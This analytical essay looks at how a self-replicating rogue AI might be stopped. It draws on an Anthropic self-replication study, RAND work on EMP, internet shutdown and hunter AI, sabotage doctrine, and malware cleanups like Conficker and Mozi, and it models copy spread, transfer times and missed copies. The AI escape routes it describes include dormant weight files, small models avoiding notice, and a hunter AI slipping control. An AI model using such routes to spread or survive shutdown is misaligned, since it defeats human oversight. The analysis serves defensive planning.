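In October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which argued that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double in a matter of days, with no central point to shut off. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Some stronger models completed the whole process, though only in simplified evaluations. The prediction that small models will match these stronger models by the end of 2026 assumes that small models keep improving at their historical rate. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic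 warns* (2026), the experiments did not show a model replicating through commercial data centres.

Security specialists disagreed about how much this proves. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the chance of such a spread isn't zero, but nobody yet knows how likely it is.

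Michael Bailey, who studies malicious software at Georgia Tech, gave the most detailed criticism in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026). He expects self-replicating models to arrive, but noted that Anthropic had used an emulated network with a trivial flaw, and said that agents will struggle against well-secured devices. He also objected to the word "self-replicating" because the experiments split a model across several devices instead of putting a full copy on each.

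Dividing a model across devices lets it run on weak machines, but it also makes each running instance fragile. The instance stops when any of its devices drops out, unless other devices hold spare copies of the missing parts. If a model needs eight devices and each has a 90% chance of staying online for a day, the chance that all eight do is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

### How long a copy takes

O'Reilly's main argument against the danger was the amount of data an AI would have to move. He compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, thinks the world is "rapidly approaching" a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

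Transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the speed of the link. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so sending one over a link that carries 10^9 bits per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Size of the weights | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (the example model at 8 bits) | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
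| 500 gigabytes (the same model at 4 bits) | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 100 gigabytes (O'Reilly's figure) | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 15 gigabytes (30 billion parameters at 4 bits) | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |

These times are minimums, which assume that no other traffic uses the link and that the disks can match its speed. Writing the terabyte to a hard disk takes over an hour, however fast the network is.

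O'Reilly is right that a terabyte leaving an ordinary office in one afternoon ought to attract attention. It would stand out less at an AI developer, where moving large models between servers is routine, as Air and colleagues point out. Smaller models are also much harder to notice, because a file like the 15-gigabyte one in the table is only about the size of a few films.

Responders have to act within these times. OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to end a training run in September 2026, which would have been long enough to send the terabyte file in the example over a 1-gigabit link. In 35 seconds, the maximum delay of Control Room, the same link could carry only 4.4 gigabytes, less than half a per cent of the file. But the copying would end there only if someone stopped the transfer as well as the inference.

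A developer can also use the arithmetic for defence. Text answers need very little bandwidth, so the developer can cap the total traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, sending a terabyte would take just over nine days. The cap would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive and carrying it out. A drive that writes a gigabyte per second can receive a terabyte in about 17 minutes.

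Copying also speeds up as copies accumulate, because each copy can be the source of another. If every holder of the terabyte file sends it to one new machine every 2.2 hours, the number of copies doubles each time, and one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, or about 22 hours. Few real transfers would go so smoothly, but popular open weights do spread from many sources at once, and there may be thousands of copies before a court has read an application to delete them.

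### Removing a fixed number of copies

Suppose responders have a list of 100 copies and an independent 99% chance of removing each one. The chance of removing all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of missing at least one. On average, they would miss one copy.

| Number of copies | 99% chance for each | 99.9% chance for each | 99.99% chance for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
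| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

The percentages in the table are the chances of removing every copy. If there are ten times as many copies, the failure rate per copy must be ten times lower to keep the same chance. To be 99% sure of removing all 100 copies, responders must have no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each one. Removing 99% of copies would be a great success against ordinary piracy, but one surviving weight file is enough to bring the model back.

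### Copies that multiply

The calculation changes if the copies make more copies during the clean-up. Suppose each running copy makes new ones at an average rate of a per day, while responders remove each copy at an average rate of b per day. Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear.

The next thing to happen to a copy is either its removal, with probability b/(a + b), or the making of a new copy, with probability a/(a + b). If responders remove it, the line has ended. If it makes a new copy, there are two lines, and both have to die out, which happens with probability q². Therefore:

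q = b/(a + b) + [a/(a + b)] × q²

Multiplying by (a + b) and rearranging gives aq² − (a + b)q + b = 0, which factors into (q − 1)(aq − b) = 0. The two solutions are q = 1 and q = b/a.

If a is no greater than b, then b/a is at least 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so q = 1 and extinction is certain. If a is greater than b, then q = b/a. The chance that the line has died out starts at zero and grows over time at a rate of (1 − q)(b − aq). This rate falls towards zero as q approaches b/a, so q never gets past b/a to reach 1. Starting from N copies, all N lines have to die out, so the probability of extinction is (b/a)^N.

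The ratio b/a equals the time the copies would take to double without interference, divided by the time responders take to remove half of any given batch. Suppose the copies double every three days, which fits the "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman expect. Suppose also that removing half a batch takes ten days, the median time companies need to detect an intrusion according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which Air and colleagues cite. This assumption favors the responders, because they must detect a copy before they can remove it. Then b/a is 3/10, and a single copy would die out with a probability of 30%, two copies with 9%, and four with less than 1%.

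Acting early therefore matters a great deal when a exceeds b. Once there are many copies, responders can realistically eliminate them only by changing the rates. They could cut the removal time from ten days to under three, or secure so many devices that the copies take more than ten days to double. Either change would bring a below b and make extinction certain.

Even when copies are certain to die out, the process can be slow. If the number of copies would double every three days without intervention, and responders remove half of any batch every two days, the total halves about every six days. At that rate, going from 1,000 copies to one would take around 60 days.

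### Dormant files and shared failures

This model doesn't account for a weight file on an unplugged disk. The file neither makes copies nor shows up in a search for running ones, so both of its rates are close to zero. When b exceeds a, the number of running copies eventually falls to zero under the formula, but the file is still on the disk. If someone loads it a year later, after responders have relaxed and the ratio of b to a has returned to 3/10, the new copy has a 70% chance of starting a lasting spread. If it dies out, the same person can load the file again. Extinction in the formula therefore means only that nothing is running, and a claim of complete termination has to account for stored files separately.

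The formulas also assume that copies survive or disappear independently, but real copies often share a weakness or a hiding place. Suppose the 100 copies in the example are all encrypted with one key, and responders have a 99% chance of destroying every copy of that key. Each weight file still has a 99% chance of becoming unreadable, but they all become unreadable together, so the chance of complete success rises from 37% to 99%.

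Shared failures can also make the result worse than the formula predicts. A second search that was independent of the first would find 99% of the copies the first had missed, raising the chance of removing all 100 from 37% to 99%. But if the search tool can't read a certain type of backup tape, it will miss the same tapes both times. Similarly, a country that refuses to cooperate will probably refuse a second request too.

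Multiplying copies can share weaknesses too. According to the formula, twenty copies with b/a at one half have about a one in a million chance of dying out. But if all twenty spread through the same flaw in one brand of device, and there is a 30% chance that the manufacturer repairs the flaw on every device before the copies find another, the chance of extinction is at least 30%. The repair would stop all the copies from multiplying, and responders could then remove them one by one. Zhou and Freeman consider the main difference between an AI and ordinary malware to be that an AI could work out unfamiliar devices on its own. An AI with that ability would depend less on any single flaw, so a repair would be less likely to stop every copy.

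## Destroying processors and destroying storage

Someone who can't find every copy of a model might try to destroy the machines that could run it. "Destroying the hardware" can mean destroying accelerators, which removes the means to run the model but leaves its weight file on disk. It can also mean destroying drives, which removes the file but leaves accelerators that could run another copy of the model, or any other model that fits in their memory.

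A server often contains both processors and storage, so crushing it destroys both. However, a fire in a large developer's main data centre could destroy all of the developer's accelerators but only one of its copies of the weights.

### Four possible outcomes

| | Accelerators survive | Accelerators destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights survive** | Load the file again, usually within minutes | Rent or buy other accelerators, then load the file |
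| **Weights destroyed** | Find another copy, or train again on the same accelerators | Replace the accelerators, then train again |

If both survive, the attack has ended a run at most, and the operator can restart the model as after any power cut.

If only the weights survive, how soon the model can run again depends on how quickly its owner can get other hardware. Suppose a company loses the two servers that run the terabyte example model but has a copy of the file in another city. It could rent two more servers, send the file over a 1-gigabit link in 2.2 hours and restart the model the same day. If nobody will rent to the company, or accelerators are scarce, it may have to wait months for new ones.

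If only the accelerators survive, the company has no model of its own to run on them. RAND notes that weights are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and the company would have to repeat much of that spending to train a replacement. It could download an open-weight model and run it the same day, but that would be a different model. The surviving accelerators also shorten the wait, because a company that still has 10,000 of them can begin the 290-day training run from the earlier example at once.

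If both are gone, the company has to buy the 10,000 accelerators before those 290 days can begin. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they would cost $300 million. The training data and code may survive on other drives, and the engineers still know how they built the model.

The weights are therefore the better target while only one copy exists. Once there are copies that nobody can reach, the accelerators may be the only target left.

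### The Guardian's laptops

In 2013 the British government made the Guardian destroy storage that held secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, even though copies existed abroad. The Irish Times' *Guardian reveals how it destroyed NSA, GCHQ files* reports the Guardian's account. On 20 July, in the basement of the newspaper's London offices, a senior editor and a computer expert used angle grinders on the hard drives and memory chips that held the encrypted files. Technicians from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, watched and took notes.

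The government had threatened legal action unless the Guardian surrendered or destroyed the material. The editor, Alan Rusbridger, told officials that other copies existed outside the country, but they still insisted. DW's *Muzzling the press* reports that copies remained intact in Brazil and the United States, and quotes Rusbridger calling the destruction a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism". Twelve days after the destruction, the Guardian published a story from the same leak about American funding of GCHQ.

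Rusbridger was right that the destruction could not stop the reporting. But officials had also said they feared that Russia or China would hack into the newspaper's network, and destroying the London copy helped with that because nobody could then steal the files from those drives. A developer that finds its weights on a poorly guarded research server has the same reason to destroy that copy, even if it keeps others, but it can't claim to have ended the model by doing so.

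The Intercept's *The Way GCHQ Obliterated The Guardian’s Laptops May Have Revealed More* (2015) reports that the destruction took over three hours and extended beyond the drives to the main processors and the chips that controlled the trackpads, keyboards and power supply. Two technologists, Mustafa Al-Bassam and Richard Tynan, later examined the remains and suggested that GCHQ had targeted every part that could retain data after the loss of the main drive. They said a trackpad controller can hold up to 2 megabits.

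At that size, storing the terabyte model would take 4 million trackpad controllers, but just one could hold more than 7,000 encryption keys of 32 bytes each. Security specialist Dan Kaminsky told The Intercept that keys can be stored "pretty much anywhere". He thought the exercise was half theatre and half a response to a real threat, since GCHQ might itself hide something in a trackpad.

Servers have small chips of this kind too, on the main circuit board, the network cards and often the accelerators. These chips are too small to hold a large model, so anyone trying to remove only the weights can ignore them. They matter if an encrypted copy of the weights survives elsewhere and one of the chips might contain its key. In that case, someone who uses the most drastic method in NIST's guidelines to destroy the drives could still leave behind the key a thief needs to decrypt that copy.

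### One per cent of a million accelerators

Suppose copies of the terabyte model have spread beyond anyone's reach, so governments destroy accelerators instead. Suppose also that the world has 1 million suitable accelerators, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that governments destroy 99% of them, leaving 10,000. Since each running instance needs at least 13, the remaining accelerators could run about 769 instances (10,000 ÷ 13).

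In practice, the number of instances would be lower. If the surviving accelerators are in servers of eight, each instance takes up two servers, or 16 accelerators, and the number falls to 625. Accelerators scattered across different countries would be of little use for a model this size, because they have to exchange data constantly while it runs. Still, preventing every instance would mean leaving fewer than 13 accelerators together anywhere. Leaving fewer than 13 in total would mean destroying at least 999,988 of the million.

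Compression makes the target harder still. At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs 7 accelerators, so the same 10,000 could run about 1,428 instances, nearly twice as many. A smaller derivative with 30 billion parameters would take up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Five copies of its weights would fit on one accelerator, so the surviving accelerators could hold 50,000 copies. It would also fit on some gaming graphics cards, which probably wouldn't be among the million on the governments' list. The smaller model matters only if it still has the skill that caused the alarm.

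A patient user may not need accelerators. A server with more than a terabyte of main memory can hold a terabyte of weights and do the arithmetic on its ordinary processors. If it reads memory at 500 gigabytes per second and must read all the weights for every token, it produces one token every two seconds, so a 500-token answer would take about 17 minutes. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, so they would run faster.

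The destruction would still limit the AI's scale considerably. The original million accelerators could have run almost 77,000 instances. If each instance could probe ten company networks for weaknesses in a day, the daily total would fall from about 769,000 networks to 7,690, and defenders might be able to keep up. Training would also be 100 times slower. In principle, the full million accelerators could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three days, while the remaining 10,000 would need 290 days.

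These gains last only until factories replace the chips. If manufacturers could make a million accelerators a year, they would restore the original supply in about 12 months, unless governments also controlled the factories and their customers. Owners who expected the campaign would hide their accelerators, and the people most determined to run the model would have the strongest reason to do so, so they would probably hold a disproportionate share of the surviving chips.

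The cost would fall mostly on other people. At $30,000 each, the 990,000 lost accelerators would be worth nearly $30 billion, and most of them would have been running something harmless, such as a hospital's diagnostic model. An electromagnetic pulse would be even less selective because it can damage electronics over a wide area.

### Isolating a system or destroying its processors

Isolation and processor destruction have one thing in common, which is that the weight file survives both. They differ in almost everything else.

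| | Isolating the system | Destroying its processors |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds, if the administrator knows which connections to cut | Minutes or hours for each machine |
| Reversibility | Someone restores the connection | The owner has to find other accelerators |
| Evidence kept | Files, logs and the contents of memory, though a system that is still running could alter them | Files and logs on surviving drives, but nothing that was only in memory |
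| Cost | Loss of service while the isolation lasts | Loss of service and of the hardware |
| What survives | Weights, software, accelerators and perhaps a running instance | Weights and software |
| Upkeep | Somebody has to maintain it, and it fails if anyone reconnects the system or the system finds another route | None, but the owner can run the weights on other accelerators |

Destroying accelerators by hand is slow. A crew that crushed one a minute, day and night, would need a week for 10,000 and almost two years for a million. Explosives would be faster, but few owners would use them on their own building. Workers also have to switch a server off before they can safely take it apart, which already stops the model, so crushing the accelerators only makes restarting harder.

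Isolation is therefore the better choice in the first minutes of an emergency, and whenever the operator might have misunderstood what is happening. It also helps an investigation, because an engineer can copy the isolated server's memory, which may include the agent's current instructions or the encryption key to its files. If the agent is still active and could delete those files, the engineer may have to suspend it first.

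Destroying the processors makes sense when nobody can be trusted to keep the system isolated. The operator may be a criminal group, or a company that loses a million dollars each day its service is offline. The staff of a data centre may have to leave before a hostile army arrives. They should start with the weights, by destroying the encryption keys or the drives, because the army could carry a single drive home and run the model there. Crushing the accelerators would then prevent the army from using them to run another model.

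Destroying the chips stops an AI for long only if they are also hard to replace. If the owner can rent others the next morning, destroying the old ones is expensive and delays the AI by only a day. Confiscating the chips has most of the same effect, and the owner can get them back if the decision turns out to be wrong.

### A US agency that destroyed working equipment

Decisions of this kind are sometimes wrong. In December 2011, the Department of Homeland Security warned the US Commerce Department of a possible malware infection on its network. One affected agency was the Economic Development Administration (EDA), which had about 170 employees. A Commerce Department incident handler was supposed to send the EDA a list of the components that might be infected, but mistakenly sent a list of 146 components on the network. Only six were infected, according to Nextgov's *Commerce Trashes $170,000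 Worth of Tech to Disinfect Imaginary Viruses* (2013).

The EDA first asked to be cut off from its building's network in January 2012, believing that the infection was widespread and could reach other agencies, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Malware Infections on EDA’s Systems Were Overstated* (2013). Its staff lost email and web access, and its regional offices lost access to their databases.

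An outside contractor found what looked like malicious software, then concluded two weeks later that the detections were false alarms. CNNMoney (2013) reports that the contractor advised that simple repairs would solve the problem. But the EDA's chief information officer wanted a guarantee that no malware could persist. The outside experts could not give one because, according to the audit quoted by Fox News, it would have meant "proving that an infection could not exist rather than that one did not exist".

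The EDA decided to destroy all of its equipment. By 1 August 2012, it had destroyed more than $170,000 worth of desktop computers, printers, televisions, cameras, mice and keyboards. It then had no money left for the work, which spared the remaining equipment, worth over $3 million. The EDA intended to continue once it had more funds, according to the audit passage reproduced in *How Not to Handle a Malware Outbreak* (Lewis, 2013).

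Destroying the equipment cost $4,300, plus the value of the equipment. The agency spent more on working without its old systems and looking for a threat that wasn't there, including $1.06 million for temporary infrastructure and $823,000 for the contractor. The Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2013) put the unnecessary spending at more than $2.7 million, over half of the agency's annual technology budget. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had received the same warning and removed its malware within weeks.

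A Commerce Department official defended the response as "an abundance of caution". Caution was reasonable in January, when the agency thought a foreign state might be in its network, but much harder to justify after April, when the contractor reported no sign of a targeted attack or of unusually persistent malware. GCHQ also had keyboards destroyed, but it did so to protect secret files from foreign intelligence services, while the EDA was dealing with common malware.

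The Inspector General found no support for the isolation either, so the gentler measure was also a mistake, and an expensive one. But the Commerce Department could correct it. After taking over the recovery in 2013, the department restored nearly all of the EDA's former capabilities in just over five weeks, though it could not restore the crushed computers.

An operator who suspects that a rogue model has left copies on its machines could make the same mistake. If the operator demands proof that no copy could exist, no clean search will be conclusive, so every device will remain suspect. The EDA stopped because its budget ran out, and a richer organisation might have gone on to destroy everything.

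### What the sabotage of an AI project would terminate

Some strategists expect governments to attack one another's AI hardware. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no major power would let a rival gain complete dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that tried could expect others to sabotage its project, and that threat might deter it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

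Their example escalation ladder goes from spying to open conflict. The actions in the table are theirs, and the last column is inferred from what each action would leave behind.

| Step | Examples | What it would terminate |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's messages | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making accelerators fail more often | Possibly a training run, but theft only adds a copy |
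| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code | Running instances, and any code without a backup |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them | Running instances and, if the strike hits the data centre, the accelerators and drives there |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | More of the same, at more sites |

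A strike on a data centre might do less damage to a model than quiet tampering would, even though it looks more final. Suppose a developer plans a 290-day training run and saves a checkpoint every day, with a copy at another site. If a missile destroys the data centre on day 200, the developer loses at most a day of training. It can finish the run in 90 days if it finds another 10,000 accelerators. With only 1,000, the rest of the run would take 900 days.

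Suppose an insider begins corrupting the weights on day 200 and the developer notices on day 230. If the developer still has the checkpoint from day 199, it has lost about a month of training. If it keeps only the last seven checkpoints, all of them are corrupt, and it may have to restart training from the beginning even though every accelerator is intact. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes this kind of sabotage somewhat harder to detect. They also think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

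The paper's chapter on deterrence explains that a state could not easily protect a data centre by burying it, because construction could take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. The chapter doesn't discuss backup copies of the weights, which would be much easier to protect this way, since burying a portable drive with a terabyte of weights on it would take an afternoon.

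Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could rebuild its destroyed data centres or move the training elsewhere, and that training spread over many sites would be harder to disrupt. Backups, which they don't discuss, strengthen their objection, because a state that has kept its latest checkpoint only has to replace the machines to resume training from that point.

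They also note that China could very likely steal the weights of a current model. In a comment under their article, a defender of the proposal replies that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft may well narrow the gap, but it also puts a copy in the thief's country, so the model would still exist if the original developer later lost all its data centres.

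Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to several critics but don't directly address surviving weights. They say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because its purpose is to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable and easier to verify. They also argue that the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

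If the supply of replacement chips can be blocked, destroying processors works fairly well against a project that depends on scale. One danger Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter is a developer copying an AI researcher 10,000 times and having the copies design their successors. If each copy were a separate instance of the terabyte model, the developer would need 130,000 accelerators, or fewer if one instance could serve several researchers at once. Destroying 99% of those accelerators would leave enough for 100 copies. With the chip supply blocked, the developer could not quickly get back to 10,000, even with a perfect backup.

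The answer is much weaker for a finished model that is dangerous even when only a few copies are running. Its owner needs one weight file and 13 accelerators, and a blockade is unlikely to keep a state from getting that many. An attack would therefore have to come before training is complete. The analyst David Abecassis doubts that rivals would have time, since AI systems that design their own successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years.

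Surviving weights would strengthen an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Rehman's group argues that the threat of attack might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. That assumes the attack would destroy the whole project. A state with a hidden copy of its weights would lose less by being attacked than by giving up, so it would have even less reason to stop.

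## Ending a system that has spread across the internet

No single owner can end an AI whose copies run on thousands of machines in dozens of countries. Michael Vermeer's remark to USA Today that a shutdown could be "trivially easy" applied only to an AI in a single building or data centre. His earlier RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025), examines what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He defines a rogue AI as one that acts outside human control, in ways its developers and users did not intend.

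He considered only measures that might reach the whole world and that the US government might carry out alone and at short notice. That excluded cutting power to particular data centres, which is too local, and missile strikes on power stations or computing sites, which would be hard to extend worldwide. The remaining options were an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that attack the rogue system.

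### A nuclear pulse against electronics

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground sends out a pulse of electromagnetic energy. Wires and circuits below act as antennas and turn the pulse into voltage, which can burn out the components attached to them. The first and fastest part of the pulse does the most harm to electronics, and a slower part can damage the power grid.

The benchmark peak field is 50,000 volts per metre. A conductor 1 centimetre long would pick up 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), which may be enough to destroy a small component. But a building with metal siding and no windows weakens the field tenfold, so the same conductor inside would pick up only about 50 volts. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Vermeer suspects that large computing sites, the most likely targets, are among the better-shielded buildings.

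The damage also depends on the length and direction of the attached cables, whether the device is on, and how well its maker protected it against static electricity. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

Coverage is another difficulty, because a higher explosion reaches more ground but more weakly. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly strengthens the electromagnetic field. Peak fields require a burst below 100 kilometres. Such a burst could affect over a million square kilometres, but most of that area would receive less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, would receive more than three quarters of it.

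At that rate, it would take 50 to 100 bursts to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The bursts could not all happen at once because the air needs time to recover between them, and Vermeer doesn't say how long. An AI that still had a working connection might use the gaps to send copies elsewhere.

Other governments might also respond with nuclear weapons, because the pulse would look like a pre-emptive nuclear strike unless the United States had explained its intentions and they believed it. Vermeer notes that this applies even to partner nations. The pulse would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. If the AI survived in shielded robots or restored itself from backups, people would have lost the power, communications and computers they needed to fight it.

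Vermeer thinks the pulse is probably not viable, because all of these conditions would have to hold at once. If the targets are known, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region does less damage than the pulse would.

Even a pulse that destroyed hardware would not necessarily destroy the weights. A portable drive in a metal cupboard would probably survive because it is switched off and has no long cables attached. Its owner might have to wait years for a working power grid and new accelerators, but the file would still be complete.

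### Routes, names and cables

An internet shutdown would isolate the machines that hold copies, so the AI could not spread further or coordinate its copies. Thinh Nguyen told USA Today that shutting down the whole internet was the only way to guarantee a kill switch works, since a harness can run anywhere and often runs on several computers. Vermeer examined three ways to shut down the internet and doubts that any of them would work completely.

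The first method uses routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, by Vermeer's figure. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and routers use these announcements to choose a path for data. The largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, form the backbone. If they all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable.

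The US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based in other countries. Monitoring systems would detect the missing routes and might restore them automatically. Smaller networks could still exchange data with one another, and a capable AI might set up new routes through machines it controlled.

A more secure form of routing, in which networks check announcements against digital certificates, offers a possible shortcut. The certificates depend on five regional registries, so a government that controlled those registries could revoke the certificates of the largest networks and cause others to reject their routes. However, few networks use this form of routing. Vermeer cites a non-representative 2022 survey in which only 15% of participants had even reviewed or tested an early version.

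Another way is to attack the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this may be the most manageable of the three methods, because the United States and its allies could reach every operator.

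But the 13 servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers temporarily store recent answers. Most lookups would start to fail only after about a day. People need names because they can't remember strings of numbers, but an AI can store the numbers. A list of 10,000 machines, at 4 bytes per address, would take up 40 kilobytes.

The last way is to disable the internet's physical infrastructure. Internet companies connect their networks in buildings called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents. According to one estimate, 50 to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic.

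The internet has over 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites, connections within each country and the private networks of large technology companies. To shut it all down physically, thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to disconnect cables, with nearly every country's agreement. Vermeer considers it impossible to do this quickly enough to be useful.

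Slowing the internet would hinder a large model much more than a small one. At 100 megabits per second, sending the one-terabyte model in the example would take most of a day, while sending a 15-gigabyte model would take 20 minutes. A short message with instructions for other copies would still arrive almost immediately.

All of these methods contain the AI without eradicating it, and copies within the same building could keep exchanging data. People would have to find and remove the copies by other means and, as Vermeer points out, organise the work without the internet. They would also lose the usual way to send security updates to millions of machines. Hospitals, banks, power companies and traffic systems also depend on the internet, so a long shutdown could do great harm whether or not it stopped the AI.

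### AI that hunts the rogue system

The remaining option is to release other software onto the machines where the AI is running. Vermeer describes two kinds, neither of which exists yet.

Edward Geist came up with the idea of "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power on pointless calculations, leaving a rogue AI less for its own work. The vermin would have to break into computers and change themselves to suit each new environment. They would not delete anything, so a copy of the AI that they had slowed could run normally again once they were gone.

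Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch for use after the crisis, but he treats it as optional. The rogue AI might discover the switch and use it to disable them. Without a switch, the responders could be left with a second self-copying program spread across the internet and no easy way to remove it.

The other kind, hunter/killer AI, would enter the machines, find copies of the rogue AI and remove them. It would have to remove copies faster than the rogue AI could make them, and erase the weights rather than just delete the files.

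An AI capable of hunting down and destroying a rogue AI might also escape human control. It would need to break into well-defended systems, survive there and adapt faster than an opponent trying to destroy it. Vermeer suspects that it would need about as much independence as the rogue AI to do this, and that the restrictions needed to keep it under human control might make it too weak to win. If its developers lifted those restrictions and the hunter then stopped obeying its developers, they would face a system that had just shown it could defeat the rogue AI.

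The best argument for the hunter is that it could have more computing power. A rogue AI would have to take over scattered devices and get past their defences, while the hunter's operators could give it entire data centres. That advantage might make up for the restrictions. It is largest if the owners of the big data centres have already kept the rogue AI out, and it disappears if the rogue AI is running inside them.

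Vermeer thinks AI tools that hunt down the system are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but he calls them highly speculative. Nobody has tested such a tool against a capable AI, so this ranking is based mainly on the weaknesses of the other two options.

| Option | What it does to the system | What it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Destroys electronics or cuts off their power | Weights on shielded or unplugged devices, and anything outside the affected areas |
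| Internet shutdown | Isolates copies from one another | Every copy, whether running or stored, and any connections that people missed |
| Digital vermin | Starves running copies of computing power | All the weights, and the vermin |
| Hunter/killer AI | Erases the copies it finds | Copies on machines it can't enter or that are offline, and the hunter itself |

Vermeer suggests that governments could release the AI tools first, then restrict the internet to limit further spread, and keep the pulse as a last resort. The tools come first because they need the network to reach infected machines, but the rogue AI can use the same network in the meantime.

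### A million machines with an abandoned worm

Nobody has had to remove a rogue AI from the whole internet, but security specialists have tried to remove other self-copying programs. The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. By January 2009, a third of all Windows computers still did not have the patch installed.

Each day, every computer infected with the worm tried to contact 250 newly generated domain names, and the worm's creators could send new commands by registering just one of them. A group of companies and researchers registered or blocked the names first. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day, but the group kept them from controlling most of the network. The group directed the infected computers to a "sinkhole", a set of servers that recorded each attempt to make contact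 and sent no commands.

The worm was therefore contained in early 2009. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole's records to measure how quickly people removed it afterwards. Six years later, nearly a million machines still had it, even though its creators had abandoned it long before.

In the median country of the 62 studied, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year after its peak. At that rate, going from a million machines to one would take about 30 years. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of the old versions of Windows that the worm needed, which suggests that the owners of infected machines were less likely than most people to upgrade.

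Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to help internet providers find infected customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with these centres did better against the Conficker worm. Staff in Germany and the Netherlands said their centres had passed on data about Conficker, but providers may have ignored it because the worm no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that warned their customers said some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were infected again soon afterwards.

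The clean-up might go faster for a rogue AI, since people would presumably take it more seriously than a worm that no longer did anything. But Conficker was an easy case in some ways. Its creators had given up, Microsoft had repaired the flaw, and infected machines kept sending traffic that identified them to the defenders.

### Removing malware with an update

Police used a more direct method against Emotet, a botnet, or network of infected computers under common control. After taking over its control servers in January 2021, they sent the infected machines an update that removed the malware in April. This worked because the machines installed whatever those servers sent, so police didn't have to persuade each owner to act. But the people behind Emotet built a new network, and the malware was back by November.

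The same approach was less effective against Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and other household devices that appeared in 2019. Mozi had no central server for distributing its program, so each infected device held a copy, passed it on and kept a list of other infected devices. In late 2023, somebody sent the devices an update that removed the original program, and many people described Mozi as finished. It is still unknown whether Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities were responsible.

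Mohammed, Samaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, looked for Mozi again in 2025. They set up addresses that infected devices would try to attack, and asked the devices they found for their lists of other members. They counted an average of about 12,500 infected hosts a day, not far below the roughly 17,000 that other researchers counted in 2022. Counting internet addresses gives only an estimate of the number of devices, because several can share one address, but Mozi was plainly still spreading two years after its supposed end.

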